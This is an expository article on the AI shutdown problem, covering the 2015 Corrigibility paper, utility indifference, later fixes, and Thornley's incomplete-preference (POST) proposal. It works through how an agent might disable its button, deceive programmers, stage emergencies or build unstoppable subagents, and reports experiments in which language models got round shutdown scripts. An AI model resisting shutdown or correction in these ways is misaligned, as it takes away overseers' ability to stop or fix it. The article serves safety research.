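# The 2015 "Corrigibility" paper and the incomplete-preference approach to AI shutdown

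## The shutdown problem as the 2015 paper set it out

The shutdown problem is how to design a capable AI agent that shuts down on command, neither prevents nor causes the command, and otherwise pursues its goals well. The name comes from a short paper, *Corrigibility*, in which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked whether anyone could build a powerful agent with no incentive to resist the people correcting its mistakes, and then worked on the special case of a button that turns the agent off. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The paper appeared in January 2015 at a workshop in Austin, Texas, part of the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). MIRI had put the text online three months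 earlier and said in the accompanying blog post, *New paper* (2014), that the four had no proposal that met all their requirements.

Corrigibility is the wider notion: an agent's disposition to tolerate or assist its creators' attempts to correct it, shutdown included.

### Why an agent would resist

The agents in the paper maximize expected utility. A utility function, written U, gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent favours. To calculate an action's expected utility, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's number by the probability that the action leads to it, then adds up the products. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Only the relative sizes of the numbers matter, so doubling them all or adding five to each doesn't change the agent's choices.

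Suppose U counts the games of chess the agent will win: 100 if it keeps running, none if its programmers switch it off today. The agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they will. Leaving the switch alone is therefore worth 0.7 × 100, or 70. Disabling the switch takes time and means winning one game fewer, so it is worth 99. The agent disables the switch, even though nobody wrote a fear of death into U. The same reasoning applies if the goal is fetching coffee or curing cancer. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher whose 2008 work Soares and colleagues cite for this argument, also likes to use chess to explain it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew follows the logic easily and that adults in his audiences have stood up and shouted at him over it.

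The same reasoning applies to changes to U itself. An agent judges its future by its current utility function, and a future in which it maximizes some other function, U\*, will usually score badly by U. Even if the agent understands that its programmers gave it U by mistake and meant to give it U\*, it will still rate the correction as a loss. So it has a reason to hide the mistake, and in the worst case to behave like a U\*-maximizer until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Soares and colleagues thought this mattered because programmers are unlikely to specify complex goals correctly on the first try. With the software of 2015, programmers could correct a mistake by simply stopping the program and editing it.

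Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* weakens the claim about "almost any U". Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires and asked which choices those desires would tend to favour. He found a bias towards preserving its desires, which supports the argument about changes to U, but no bias towards survival, since a random draw can just as well produce an agent that wants an early end. The result perhaps does less to reduce the practical worry, because engineers pick goals to get some task done, and shutdown usually interrupts a task. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the claim about preserving goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality, which means taking suitable means to one's ends, does not require an agent to keep the ends it has.

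### What counts as corrigible

Soares and colleagues listed four properties of a corrigible agent. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them, even though most utility functions would give it reason to. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage. And it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it modifies itself or creates new agents, so any agent it builds must be corrigible too.

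"Corrigibility" rejects two quick fixes. One is to add penalties to U for deceiving the programmers, blocking the button, or building an agent without one. The penalties leave the original incentive in place, so an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers will look for an exotic way to influence their beliefs that U doesn't define as deception. The paper objects to the search itself, even when everyone expects it to fail, because a system that spends its effort looking for ways around its makers is already badly designed. It compares the fix to repairing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

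The other fix is to make the agent uncertain about its utility function so that it can learn from human objections. "Corrigibility" gives a deliberately crude example. Programmers tell an agent to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans, and they assume it will adjust if they express dissatisfaction with something alarming it does. The agent wants to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it will resist anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it was never uncertain about the rule that determines what it learns about.

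This second rejection is more contested. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to satisfy human preferences that it does not fully know. Such an agent can treat a shutdown request as evidence that continuing would be bad, and so comply. This is a fair answer if the agent's way of learning preferences is sound, but it is less reassuring in the 2015 example, where the way the agent learns them is itself the mistake.

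A weak program is easy to turn off, but shutdown becomes difficult when an agent can think of disabling the shutdown code, physically guarding the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building other agents that have no button. Shutdown is a crude form of correction, and a button press is about the smallest event that could prompt all of these responses. Soares and colleagues wanted a case small enough to analyze mathematically, and did not expect anyone to install their button on a real machine. Yudkowsky and Soares now regret the choice a little. In the online companion to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, they wish they had called it something like the preference-learning problem, since the question was always how an agent could accept one more piece of information about what it ought to want.

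### The three-step model

In the model, the agent first takes an action a₁ from a finite set A₁. It then makes an observation o from a finite set O. If o is in a subset of O called Press, the agent learns that the programmers have pressed the button. Finally, it takes an action a₂ from a finite set A₂, which includes ways of shutting down. The agent assigns probability p(o ; a₁) to observing o after doing a₁, and its utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) scores the whole sequence.

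The agent plans backwards. For each first action and each observation it works out its best final move:

A₂(a₁, o) = the a₂ that maximizes U(a₁, o, a₂)

Knowing how it would finish in every case, it picks the first action with the highest expected utility:

A₁ = the a₁ that maximizes Σₒ p(o ; a₁) · U(a₁, o, A₂(a₁, o))

The first action can cause problems in two ways. Because p depends on a₁, the first action can change how likely a press is, for example by jamming the button or winning over the person next to it. Because U depends directly on a₁, the first action can also have effects that continue after the press. For example, the agent might create a subagent (another agent or program that it builds or controls) that keeps working after the original machine has shut down.

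In this setting, the programmers have two utility functions. U_N, for normal operation, is a first and possibly flawed attempt to state what they want, and they do not trust it. U_S rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues assumed that someone could write U_S but admitted this was unrealistic. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it immediately dropped the controls of its heavy machinery, and if it had to take down everything it had built first, parts of the agent would have to stay active for days.

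The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* companion explains why it fails to do what a programmer would naturally try, running the agent on U_N and adding code that swaps in U_S when the button is pressed. Until the button is pressed, the agent judges everything by U_N, and the swap is a loss by that measure, so a capable agent would delete the code or keep people away from the button. The 2015 paper therefore looks for a single function U that the agent keeps throughout, combining U_N and U_S to specify what the agent should value whether or not the button is pressed.

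### The five desiderata

Soares and colleagues set five requirements for U, which they called desiderata and described as a minimum:

1. If the programmers press the button, U must give the agent an incentive to shut down.
2. U must not give the agent an incentive to prevent the press.
3. U must not give the agent an incentive to press the button itself or to cause the press in some other way.
4. U must give the agent an incentive to construct subagents and successors only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
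5. Otherwise, the agent should maximize U_N.

Most of these desiderata restrict what the agent has reason to do, which is stricter than restricting only what it does. An agent that wants to break the button but cannot reach it fails Desideratum 2. The list is also narrower than the four marks of corrigibility, since it doesn't require the agent to repair a button that has broken by accident. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) later used an even shorter statement, with no separate clause about subagents. *Corrigibility* tried two ways of building U, and neither met all five desiderata.

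Desideratum 3 is the one that people dispute. Soares and colleagues had in mind an agent that places a high value on having its button pressed but cannot reach the button. The programmers keep the button for emergencies, so the agent's best plan may be to create one by doing something harmful enough that they rush to turn it off. Without this case in mind, the desideratum can seem fussy, because an agent that wants its button pressed does not sound dangerous.

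Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, think designers can manage this danger, and they propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Designers get useful work from such an agent by putting shutdown out of its reach and offering it as a reward. In one example, the shutdown button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock. An agent that cannot hack does its tasks to earn access, while one that learns to hack opens the safe and turns itself off, which is a relatively harmless use of hacking. An agent might also try to manipulate people into shutting it down. For example, one built to produce cute animal pictures might start making disturbing ones so that someone turns it off. Its makers lose that agent, but they learn from the episode and set up the next one so that misbehaving serves its goal less well than working does. They might, for instance, respond to bad behaviour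 with a slow shutdown that first cuts the agent's computing power to a level at which it can no longer scheme.

This works if the agent's first misbehavior is as minor as producing a folder of nasty pictures. Desideratum 3 is meant for agents whose first misbehavior might be much worse, and Goldstein and Robinson say they are open to the possibility that no setup is safe for a superintelligent agent. They also grant that their agents may not be especially corrigible, since an agent that wants to be shut down has a reason to resist anyone who tries to remove that goal. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) develops a similar proposal, with shutdown as the primary goal and useful work as the fallback, and describes two ways it could go wrong. The agent might destroy a great deal in trying to reach the button. Its owners might also respond to each shutdown by making the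 next one harder, until the agent no longer shuts down when it should.

Thorstad drops the requirement for a different reason. He does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. That seems right. An agent that warns its programmers about its own malfunction makes them more likely to press the shutdown button, and nobody would want to train it not to warn them. But this only shows that Desideratum 3 is too broad, and the staged emergency remains just as worrying.

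### Whether agents resist by default

All of this presupposes that agents will resist shutdown unless someone designs them not to, and Thorstad doubts that the usual argument shows this. Staying switched on may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals taken together, because the others may include respect for what people want. Predicting resistance therefore requires assumptions about everything the agent values and how much weight it gives each thing. He is no more impressed by the experimental evidence, the most comprehensive of which, in his judgement, comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. By Thorstad's account, they set thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown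 and answered further problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4, which fell to 2 per cent once the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then tried clearer instructions, which also told models how to let the shutdown happen, on three models that did not include Grok 4. These removed the effect entirely, even when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them. The models were most likely trying to finish the task they had been set. That counts against a survival instinct, but it is quite close to what the 2015 argument predicts, in which the agent also resists only because shutdown gets in the way of its task.

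Newer models mostly shut down when told to, provided they can check who is telling them. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, took recorded software sessions between agents and developers, inserted a shutdown request partway through, and gave the model a tool for verifying the request's signature. Over 63,000 trials with seven models, the rate of non-compliance was 0.8 per cent on one set of coding tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent on conversations with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never went above 0.3 per cent. Without the verification tool, Qwen's rate on those tasks rose to 47.5 per cent and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23 per cent. Much of the refusal therefore looks like reasonable suspicion of an unsigned request.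 In the developer conversations, however, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine, and the most common reason models gave in those cases was that the task came first. These experiments test Desideratum 1, whether an agent shuts down once the request arrives. As Biyani and colleagues point out, they do not test Desideratum 2, because an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending the request would get a perfect score.

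## Why combined utility functions and utility indifference fail

### A fixed payoff for shutting down

The most direct combined utility function keeps U_N while the button is unpressed and gives the agent a fixed utility, c, for shutting down once someone presses it. After a press, the agent shuts down if doing so yields more utility than carrying on. Under U_S alone, the agent would behave the same way whatever the value of c. Choosing c becomes hard when U_S is combined with U_N, because the agent can then compare the pressed and unpressed cases and steer towards the one that yields more utility.

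Suppose the agent can carry on as normal, act to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, or act to cause it to be pressed. Either kind of manipulation reduces its utility by one unit.

| First action | Utility if unpressed | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Prevent the press | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Cause the press | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

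Preventing the press beats carrying on when 8.1 + 0.1c is more than 5 + 0.5c, that is, when c is below 7.75. Causing the press beats carrying on when c is above 10.25. Theorems 1 and 2 of "Corrigibility" generalize these results. The agent prefers a given costly action that makes a press less likely if the payoff is low enough, and a given costly action that makes a press more likely if the payoff is high enough.

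The safe range for c depends on how much utility the agent loses by manipulating people. If it loses 0.1 instead of 1, the agent prevents the press when c is below 9.775 and causes it when c is above 10.025. As the loss falls towards zero, the range closes in on 10, the most utility the agent can get with the button unpressed. A more capable agent will presumably find ways to manipulate people that lose it less utility, which makes it harder to choose a safe c by rough estimate.

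Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, got the same result in a simulation. His agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to stop petrol production, after which it does best to build electric cars. It can also build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. The agent lobbied for a later press when an electric car was worth 1.5 after the press, and for an earlier one when it was worth 2.5. Of the values Holtman tried, only a value of 2 stopped the lobbying.

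In the three-action example, the programmers could set c to 10. In practice, they would not know the right value in advance, and it would change over time. An agent that wins the lottery expects far more from U_N than from shutting down, so it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. If it later expects far less from U_N, it has a reason to press the button itself. The payoff therefore has to adjust as the agent's expectations change.

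### How utility indifference works

Stuart Armstrong had already proposed a payoff of this kind in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An ordinary AI would take control of the detonator before defecting, but one that valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully would have no reason to do so.

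Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to their three-step model by adding a correction term, f, to U_S:

U = U_N if the button is not pressed

U = U_S + f(a₁) if the button is pressed

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

Here E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] means the U_N the agent expects after taking first action a₁, given that the button stays unpressed. This expectation is the first part of f, a bonus that compensates the agent for what it would have had without a press, so it has no reason to prevent one. The second part is a penalty that takes away what the agent expects to get from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press.

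Once the button has been pressed, f is a constant, because it depends on the first action and not on the last. Adding a constant changes no choices, so the agent picks its final action exactly as a U_S-maximizer would, and shuts down. This is Theorem 3. Before the press, the agent works out what the pressed case is worth:

E[U | pressed; a₁] = E[U_S | pressed; a₁] + E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁] = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁]

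The two U_S terms cancel, so for any first action, expected utility is the same whether or not the button is pressed. The probability of a press therefore doesn't affect the agent's choice, and the agent takes whichever first action has the highest E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] (Theorem 4). It will not give up any U_N just to change that probability. In the earlier example, carrying on is worth 10 and either manipulation is worth 9, regardless of the utility of shutdown.

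Theorem 5 restates this in terms of behaviour. Until the agent sees whether the button has been pressed, it acts exactly like a U_N-maximizer that is sure nobody will press it. If nobody does, it carries on as an ordinary U_N-maximizer. Because the agent plans as if it will never be shut down, it has no reason to prepare for shutdown.

### Subagents that will not stop

For example, the agent might be starting a construction project and have to write the software that will run the heavy machinery. It can write software that safely stops the machines when someone presses the button, or slightly quicker software that ignores the button. Suppose the quick version is worth 10 by U_N but −1000 by U_S if someone presses the button, because the machines keep going. The careful version is worth 9.99 by U_N and 0 by U_S.

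For the quick version, f is 10 − (−1000), or 1010, so the outcome if the button is pressed is worth −1000 + 1010 = 10. For the careful version, f is 9.99 and that outcome is worth 9.99. The agent therefore writes the quick version. It would do so even if the damage were a million times worse, because f would grow by the same amount. Theorem 6 gives the general result that the agent will accept any loss in U_S, however large, for any gain in U_N, however small. This applies to the agent's own code as well as to its subagents, so an agent that rewrites itself won't give up even the smallest amount of U_N to keep its shutdown behaviour.

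The cause is the minus sign in front of U_S. The article *Utility indifference* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, concludes that nobody should ever put a negative sign in front of a utility function. The correction removes the agent's incentive to manipulate the button, but also its only reason to care what happens after a press. With a press probability of 0.5, the same U_N and U_S combined without the correction score the quick software at −495 and the careful software at 4.995. The uncorrected agent would pick the quick version only if it thought a press less likely than about one in 100,000.

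### Managing the news

The other failure arises because the agent judges its actions as if the button will stay unpressed. In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent is about to see a coin toss that is worth 10 utils (units of utility) if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. It can instead build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means that the coin landed heads, so E[U_N | not pressed; build the arm] is 10 and the agent builds the arm.

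The coin is still fair, and the agent will be shut down with nothing half the time. But when tails comes up and the arm presses the button, f adds a bonus equal to the U_N expected in the unpressed case, which now always follows heads. The agent treats a commitment to press the button after bad news as if it prevented the bad news. This is consistent with Theorem 4, because the agent still won't sacrifice utility to make a press more or less likely. But it can gain by choosing which outcomes coincide with a press.

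The same trick works for outcomes far less likely than heads, so the agent may take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they fail. It also works in reverse. If an existing arm would press the button on heads, an unpressed button means tails, which is worth 0. Removing the arm raises the value of an unpressed button back to 5, so the agent removes it. This is much more worrying when people press the button instead of arms. An agent that expects its programmers to shut it down after something it regards as very good news has a reason to change the programmers. An agent that cannot reach its button might commit itself to staging an emergency after every disappointment so that people will press it.

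Of the five desiderata, the fixed payoff meets the first, shutting down on command. It meets the second and third, neither preventing nor causing a button press, only while c stays in the safe range. Outside that range it also fails the fifth, because the agent sacrifices U_N to manipulate the button. It does not address the fourth, on subagents, because the payoff depends only on the agent's own last action. Utility indifference meets the first and completely fails the fourth. It rules out the simplest violations of the second and third but still allows managing the news. Soares and colleagues grant that it meets the fifth on one reading. That reading is generous, because an agent that builds arms to press its own button is hardly maximizing U_N in the intended sense.

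### Armstrong's own version

Unlike the formula in "Corrigibility", Armstrong's ties the compensation to a random event between the button press and the shutdown, and this difference matters for the coin. The event could be a quantum measurement that very rarely blocks the signal. When the signal gets through, the agent receives what it would have expected if history had been the same up to that point but the signal had been blocked.

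If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the comparison is now with a world where the coin also landed tails but the signal failed, which is worth 0. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching, so the agent gains nothing by managing the news as long as it can't influence the random event.

The drawback is that the agent behaves as if the signal will always be blocked. It will stake 1 util on a bet that returns 2 if the signal is blocked, even if the chance of that is one in a million. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) proved a related result about delay. An agent that can gain 5 now or 6 later will wait, even if it knows that by then it will have switched to a different utility function and no longer care, and so it gets neither. Armstrong regarded this behaviour as part of the design. Changing the agent's values seemed safer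 to him than giving a possible superintelligence false beliefs, which might have unpredictable effects. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) later named the effect "effective disbelief" and listed it among the effects designers might deliberately aim for.

An agent that is indifferent to shutdown may be unable to avoid bad bets. The post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* proves that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy both a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown and a condition requiring sensible choices between actions that leave the event equally likely.

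Soares and colleagues credit Armstrong's version with avoiding the subagent failure, but his own results suggest that it doesn't. He proves that the agent is indifferent between actions that affect only how well its next utility function will do, which is the same result as Theorem 6. In a footnote he concedes that such an agent might not preserve the machinery for updating its values, or might build subagents without it. He also expects that it might dismantle the button if it needed the raw materials. His version seems to fix the problem of managing the news, but not the subagent problem.

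### Holtman's version

Holtman, who revised his paper in April 2020, claims to meet all five desiderata and a sixth of his own, that the agent should maintain the sensors and actuators it will need to shut down. His agent collects rewards over many steps. When the button is pressed, it receives a bonus equal to everything it could have earned from then on under the old rewards, minus everything it can expect to earn under the new ones. Because the calculation starts from the state of the world at that moment, the bonus does not make up for gambles the agent has already lost.

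Holtman ran the coin example in his car factory. The gamble either doubled one step's production or wiped it out, and an arm would press the button after a loss. An agent using the 2015 correction took the gamble even with a 30 per cent chance of winning. Holtman's agent considered only the odds, so it refused at 40 per cent and accepted at 60. But when it accepted, it let the arm press the button, which still breaks Desideratum 3. He proposes making such arms expensive to build, so that the agent gambles without one.

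Subagents proved harder to handle. Holtman argues that the 2015 result is partly due to a model in which nothing can damage the agent's utility function. He puts the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent can lose it. The penalty in his correction is calculated for a successor that still pursues the original shutdown rewards, so a successor with corrupted rewards would earn less but face the same penalty. This is an improvement because it gives the agent a reason to protect its shutdown goals when it modifies itself.

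The agent did not always protect its ability to act on those goals. In one run, something was going to disable electric car production, the only useful work left after the button press. The agent could have prevented this by giving up one petrol car, but it did not. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 for any situation in which an agent pursuing the shutdown rewards would do too badly. With this penalty, the agent gave up the car, and it also chose a stoppable subagent over an unstoppable one to run a second assembly line. But the shutdown rewards count only finished cars, so the penalty does not apply to an unstoppable subagent that makes only engines. For such cases, Holtman assumes that advanced agents will usually want to keep control of what they build, because their plans may change. That may well be true, but Desideratum 4 requires U to provide this incentive, and Holtman is relying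 on it to arise without being built into U.

Holtman found that the minus sign also gave his agent an incentive to build a device that would sabotage electric car production if it ever detected an agent running purely on the shutdown rewards. No such agent would exist outside the calculation of the penalty, so the device would reduce the penalty without ever sabotaging real production. He redesigned the correction to remove this incentive. His follow-up, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), is more modest about the approach. It describes a safety layer that suppresses the incentive to manipulate the people making corrections "partially, and sometimes fully".

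### What the 2015 paper left open

Soares and colleagues thought managing the news might be fixable. They compared it to a standard complaint about evidential decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. They suggested replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning. The agent would ask what would happen if something held the button unpressed, whatever the coin did, rather than what the world is probably like given that the button is unpressed. The coin then stays fair, and the arm is worth 5.

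Jessica Taylor's causal indifference, from 2016, develops this idea. The agent gives weight to both U_N, evaluated with the button forced to stay unpressed, and U_S, evaluated with the button forced down. Because U_S is no longer subtracted, the agent cares about shutdown again. With equal weights, the quick construction software scores −495 and the careful version scores 4.995. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) agree that this gives an agent reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building subagents that resist it. They object that it gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed, and they report that no algorithm so far had met all the 2015 criteria for corrigibility. Arbital also records a suspicion that such an agent might misbehave because it ignores real correlations between the button and the rest of the world.

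The subagent failure looked harder to fix because it comes from a conflict between Desiderata 4 and 5. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximizer until the shutdown button is pressed must choose an option worth 10 units of U_N over one worth 9.99, regardless of what then happens to the shutdown machinery. Someone has to decide how much U_N the agent should give up to stay stoppable. Setting no limit would be a poor choice, since the agent might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

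Even with a perfect way of combining the two functions, someone would still have to write U_S. Soares and colleagues worried that an agent instructed to dispose of dangerous materials before shutting down could find a way to follow the wording of any such instruction while defeating its purpose. Holtman proposes avoiding part of this problem by having U_S reward the agent for quickly accepting a new U_N, so that people could specify how to shut down once they knew the circumstances. That seems more practical than writing a complete shutdown procedure before the agent has done anything.

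Soares and colleagues suspected that no simple combination of U_N and U_S would work. They suggested that a solution might mean abandoning utility maximization, but did not know what could replace it. Some researchers still work on utility indifference. For example, the post *defining corrigible and useful goals* proposes rewarding an agent as if it were going to reject every update, plus a small bonus for accepting them, and extends the method to subagents. Thornley (2025) takes the theorems about the fixed payoff as evidence that, under conditions that look innocuous, agents will almost always have a preference about when they are shut down. His proposal drops one of those conditions, that the agent's preferences are complete.

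## How incomplete preferences are meant to make an agent neutral about shutdown

### Where completeness enters

The 2015 model assigns every outcome a real-number utility. Its agent can lack a preference about its shutdown button only if the pressed and unpressed cases have exactly equal expected utility, so any small change to either case gives it a preference. This is why the fixed payoff was safe only in a narrow range, and why utility indifference needed a correction term that depended on the agent's first action.

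Thornley's 2024 theorems extend the result to agents that have preferences but need not have a utility function. He considers an agent that can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. His First Theorem shows that, under six conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what follows when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what follows one. The most important conditions are that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and prefers a higher chance of getting whatever it prefers. Soares and colleagues had shown that expected-utility maximizers often have an incentive to manipulate the button, and Thornley's conditions imply that the agent acts on that incentive.

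The Second Theorem concerns agents with complete preferences. An agent's preferences are complete if, given any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can run for a short or a long time and find from zero to five facts. If it is competent, it prefers more facts to fewer when the running time is the same. If its preferences are also complete and transitive, it can be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long one. It must therefore have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long trajectory. By the First Theorem, each of these preferences can lead it to interfere with the button.

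The Third Theorem concerns how much the agent will give up to interfere with the shutdown button. Suppose the agent prefers discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first, and is indifferent between shutting down right after finding 50 facts and idling for a step first. It then prefers finding nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to finding 50 facts and shutting down. It will therefore give up all 50 facts to keep the button unpressed for one more step. More patient agents will give up more, and an agent without patience is not very useful.

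Designers can be sure that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone only if it violates at least one of these conditions. Most are unpromising candidates. An agent that cannot think one step ahead is useless, and making an agent impatient makes it safer but less useful. Armstrong's correction term violates the condition that a preference between two options should not depend on what else is available, but it has the failures already described. Thornley proposes dropping completeness, which is a condition of the Second and Third Theorems but not the First.

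### Whether agents care about having interfered

Thorstad objects to a condition, used only in the First Theorem, that the agent be indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate its button. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something revolting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about what people want might prefer to keep running but still shut down on request, because it would rate a history in which it defied them as worse. Even an agent that is indifferent to its own defiance could comply because it treats the request as evidence about what people want, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

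Thornley gives practical reasons for the condition. Developers can penalize an agent for blocking access to the button, but the agent could also build a decoy button, hide behaviour that people would object to, or get other agents to do the blocking. Even if developers trained against every trick they could think of, they couldn't tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion to manipulation or just a list of forbidden tricks. They also couldn't tell how strong the aversion was. It might be strong enough to prevent manipulation throughout training but too weak to prevent it when the agent met an unusually good opportunity in the real world.

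Thorstad replies that developers need to train in this aversion only if the agent is already disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. That assumes much more than an agent that sometimes does things people don't want. Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't show that a well-meaning agent would resist shutdown, but Thornley's proposal is for agents that may not be well-meaning. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, treats full alignment as the first line of defence, a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown as the second, and incomplete preferences as the third, in case the other two fail.

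### Preferential gaps and POST

Thornley explains incomplete preferences with ice cream. He picks at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but he always takes mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. The chips improve the mint without making him prefer it to pistachio, so he has a preferential gap between the two flavors. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that remains after some improvement or worsening of one option.

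No utility function can represent these choices. The first choice would require u(pistachio) = u(mint), and the second u(pistachio) = u(mint with chips). The two mint flavours would then have equal utility, but the third choice requires u(mint with chips) > u(mint). The behaviour itself is not incoherent, and Thornley defines preference here only in terms of behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

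Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory's length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. A POST agent often prefers one trajectory to another of the same length, but it never has a preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley originally called this idea the Incomplete Preferences Proposal.

The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four over the same running time, but would have no preference between the short and long trajectories in any of the 36 pairs. It would choose at random even between a short run with five facts and a long run with none. Thornley's own preferential gap between mint and pistachio is smaller, since adding raisins to the mint would make him choose pistachio. POST also leaves open what the agent wants within each length, which could be useful facts or endless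 paperclips. Thornley hopes this makes POST easier to train than human values, which are far more complicated.

### From trajectories to lotteries

Thornley addresses the concern that an agent that chooses at random between trajectories of different lengths would resist shutdown about half the time. He argues that agents in the real world choose between lotteries, because they are never certain how long they will run. For example, resisting shutdown might give a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at the first timestep and a 99 per cent chance at the second, while allowing shutdown reverses the odds. Thornley calls these same-length lotteries because both give some probability to each length.

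He argues that a competent agent's options will always be same-length in this sense. An agent that updates its probabilities by conditioning on evidence can never raise a probability from zero. If it ever gave a certain length zero probability, no later evidence could change that, and it might accept a bet that would make it lose everything if that length occurred and gain nothing otherwise.

Thornley next argues that a POST agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. If two lotteries have no lengths in common, POST rules out a preference between any possible result of one and any possible result of the other. Thornley assumes that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second, so a POST agent has no preference between these lotteries either.

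Lotteries that share only some lengths are harder. Suppose an agent earns money for its user, and three states of the world are equally likely:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
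| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

The agent prefers A's result to B's in the first two states and has no preference in the third, where the lengths differ. If the agent preferred A to B for this seemingly good reason, it would also prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A for the same reason, so its preferences would form a circle. Thornley assumes that a competent agent avoids such circles, and that any preferences it had between partly overlapping lotteries would be like these. These assumptions imply that the agent has no preferences between such lotteries.

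### Neutrality

Thornley then adds a condition against costly shifts: an agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to make some of them more likely. For example, if a wheel decides which flavour of free ice cream a customer gets, and the server offers to bias it for a dollar, a customer with no preference between the flavours will keep the dollar. Thornley expects ordinary training to teach agents this, because an agent would waste its user's money if it bribed a barista for one of two identical coffees.

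Together, these conditions imply neutrality, meaning that the agent never accepts worse results in order to shift probability between earlier and later shutdown. More exactly, if X and Y are same-length lotteries, and X is at least as good as Y given each possible length and better given at least one, the agent always chooses X over Y. The agent has no preference between what X yields at one length and what X yields at another, so Y's different probabilities for those lengths cannot make up for its worse results.

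Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. If it resists, it gives up one paperclip but is much more likely to get a second timestep in which it can make paperclips.

| | Paperclips if it runs for one timestep | Paperclips if it runs for two | Chance of running for two | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
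| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately at each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown yields more paperclips at both lengths, 1 rather than 0 and 3 rather than 2, so the neutral agent allows it.

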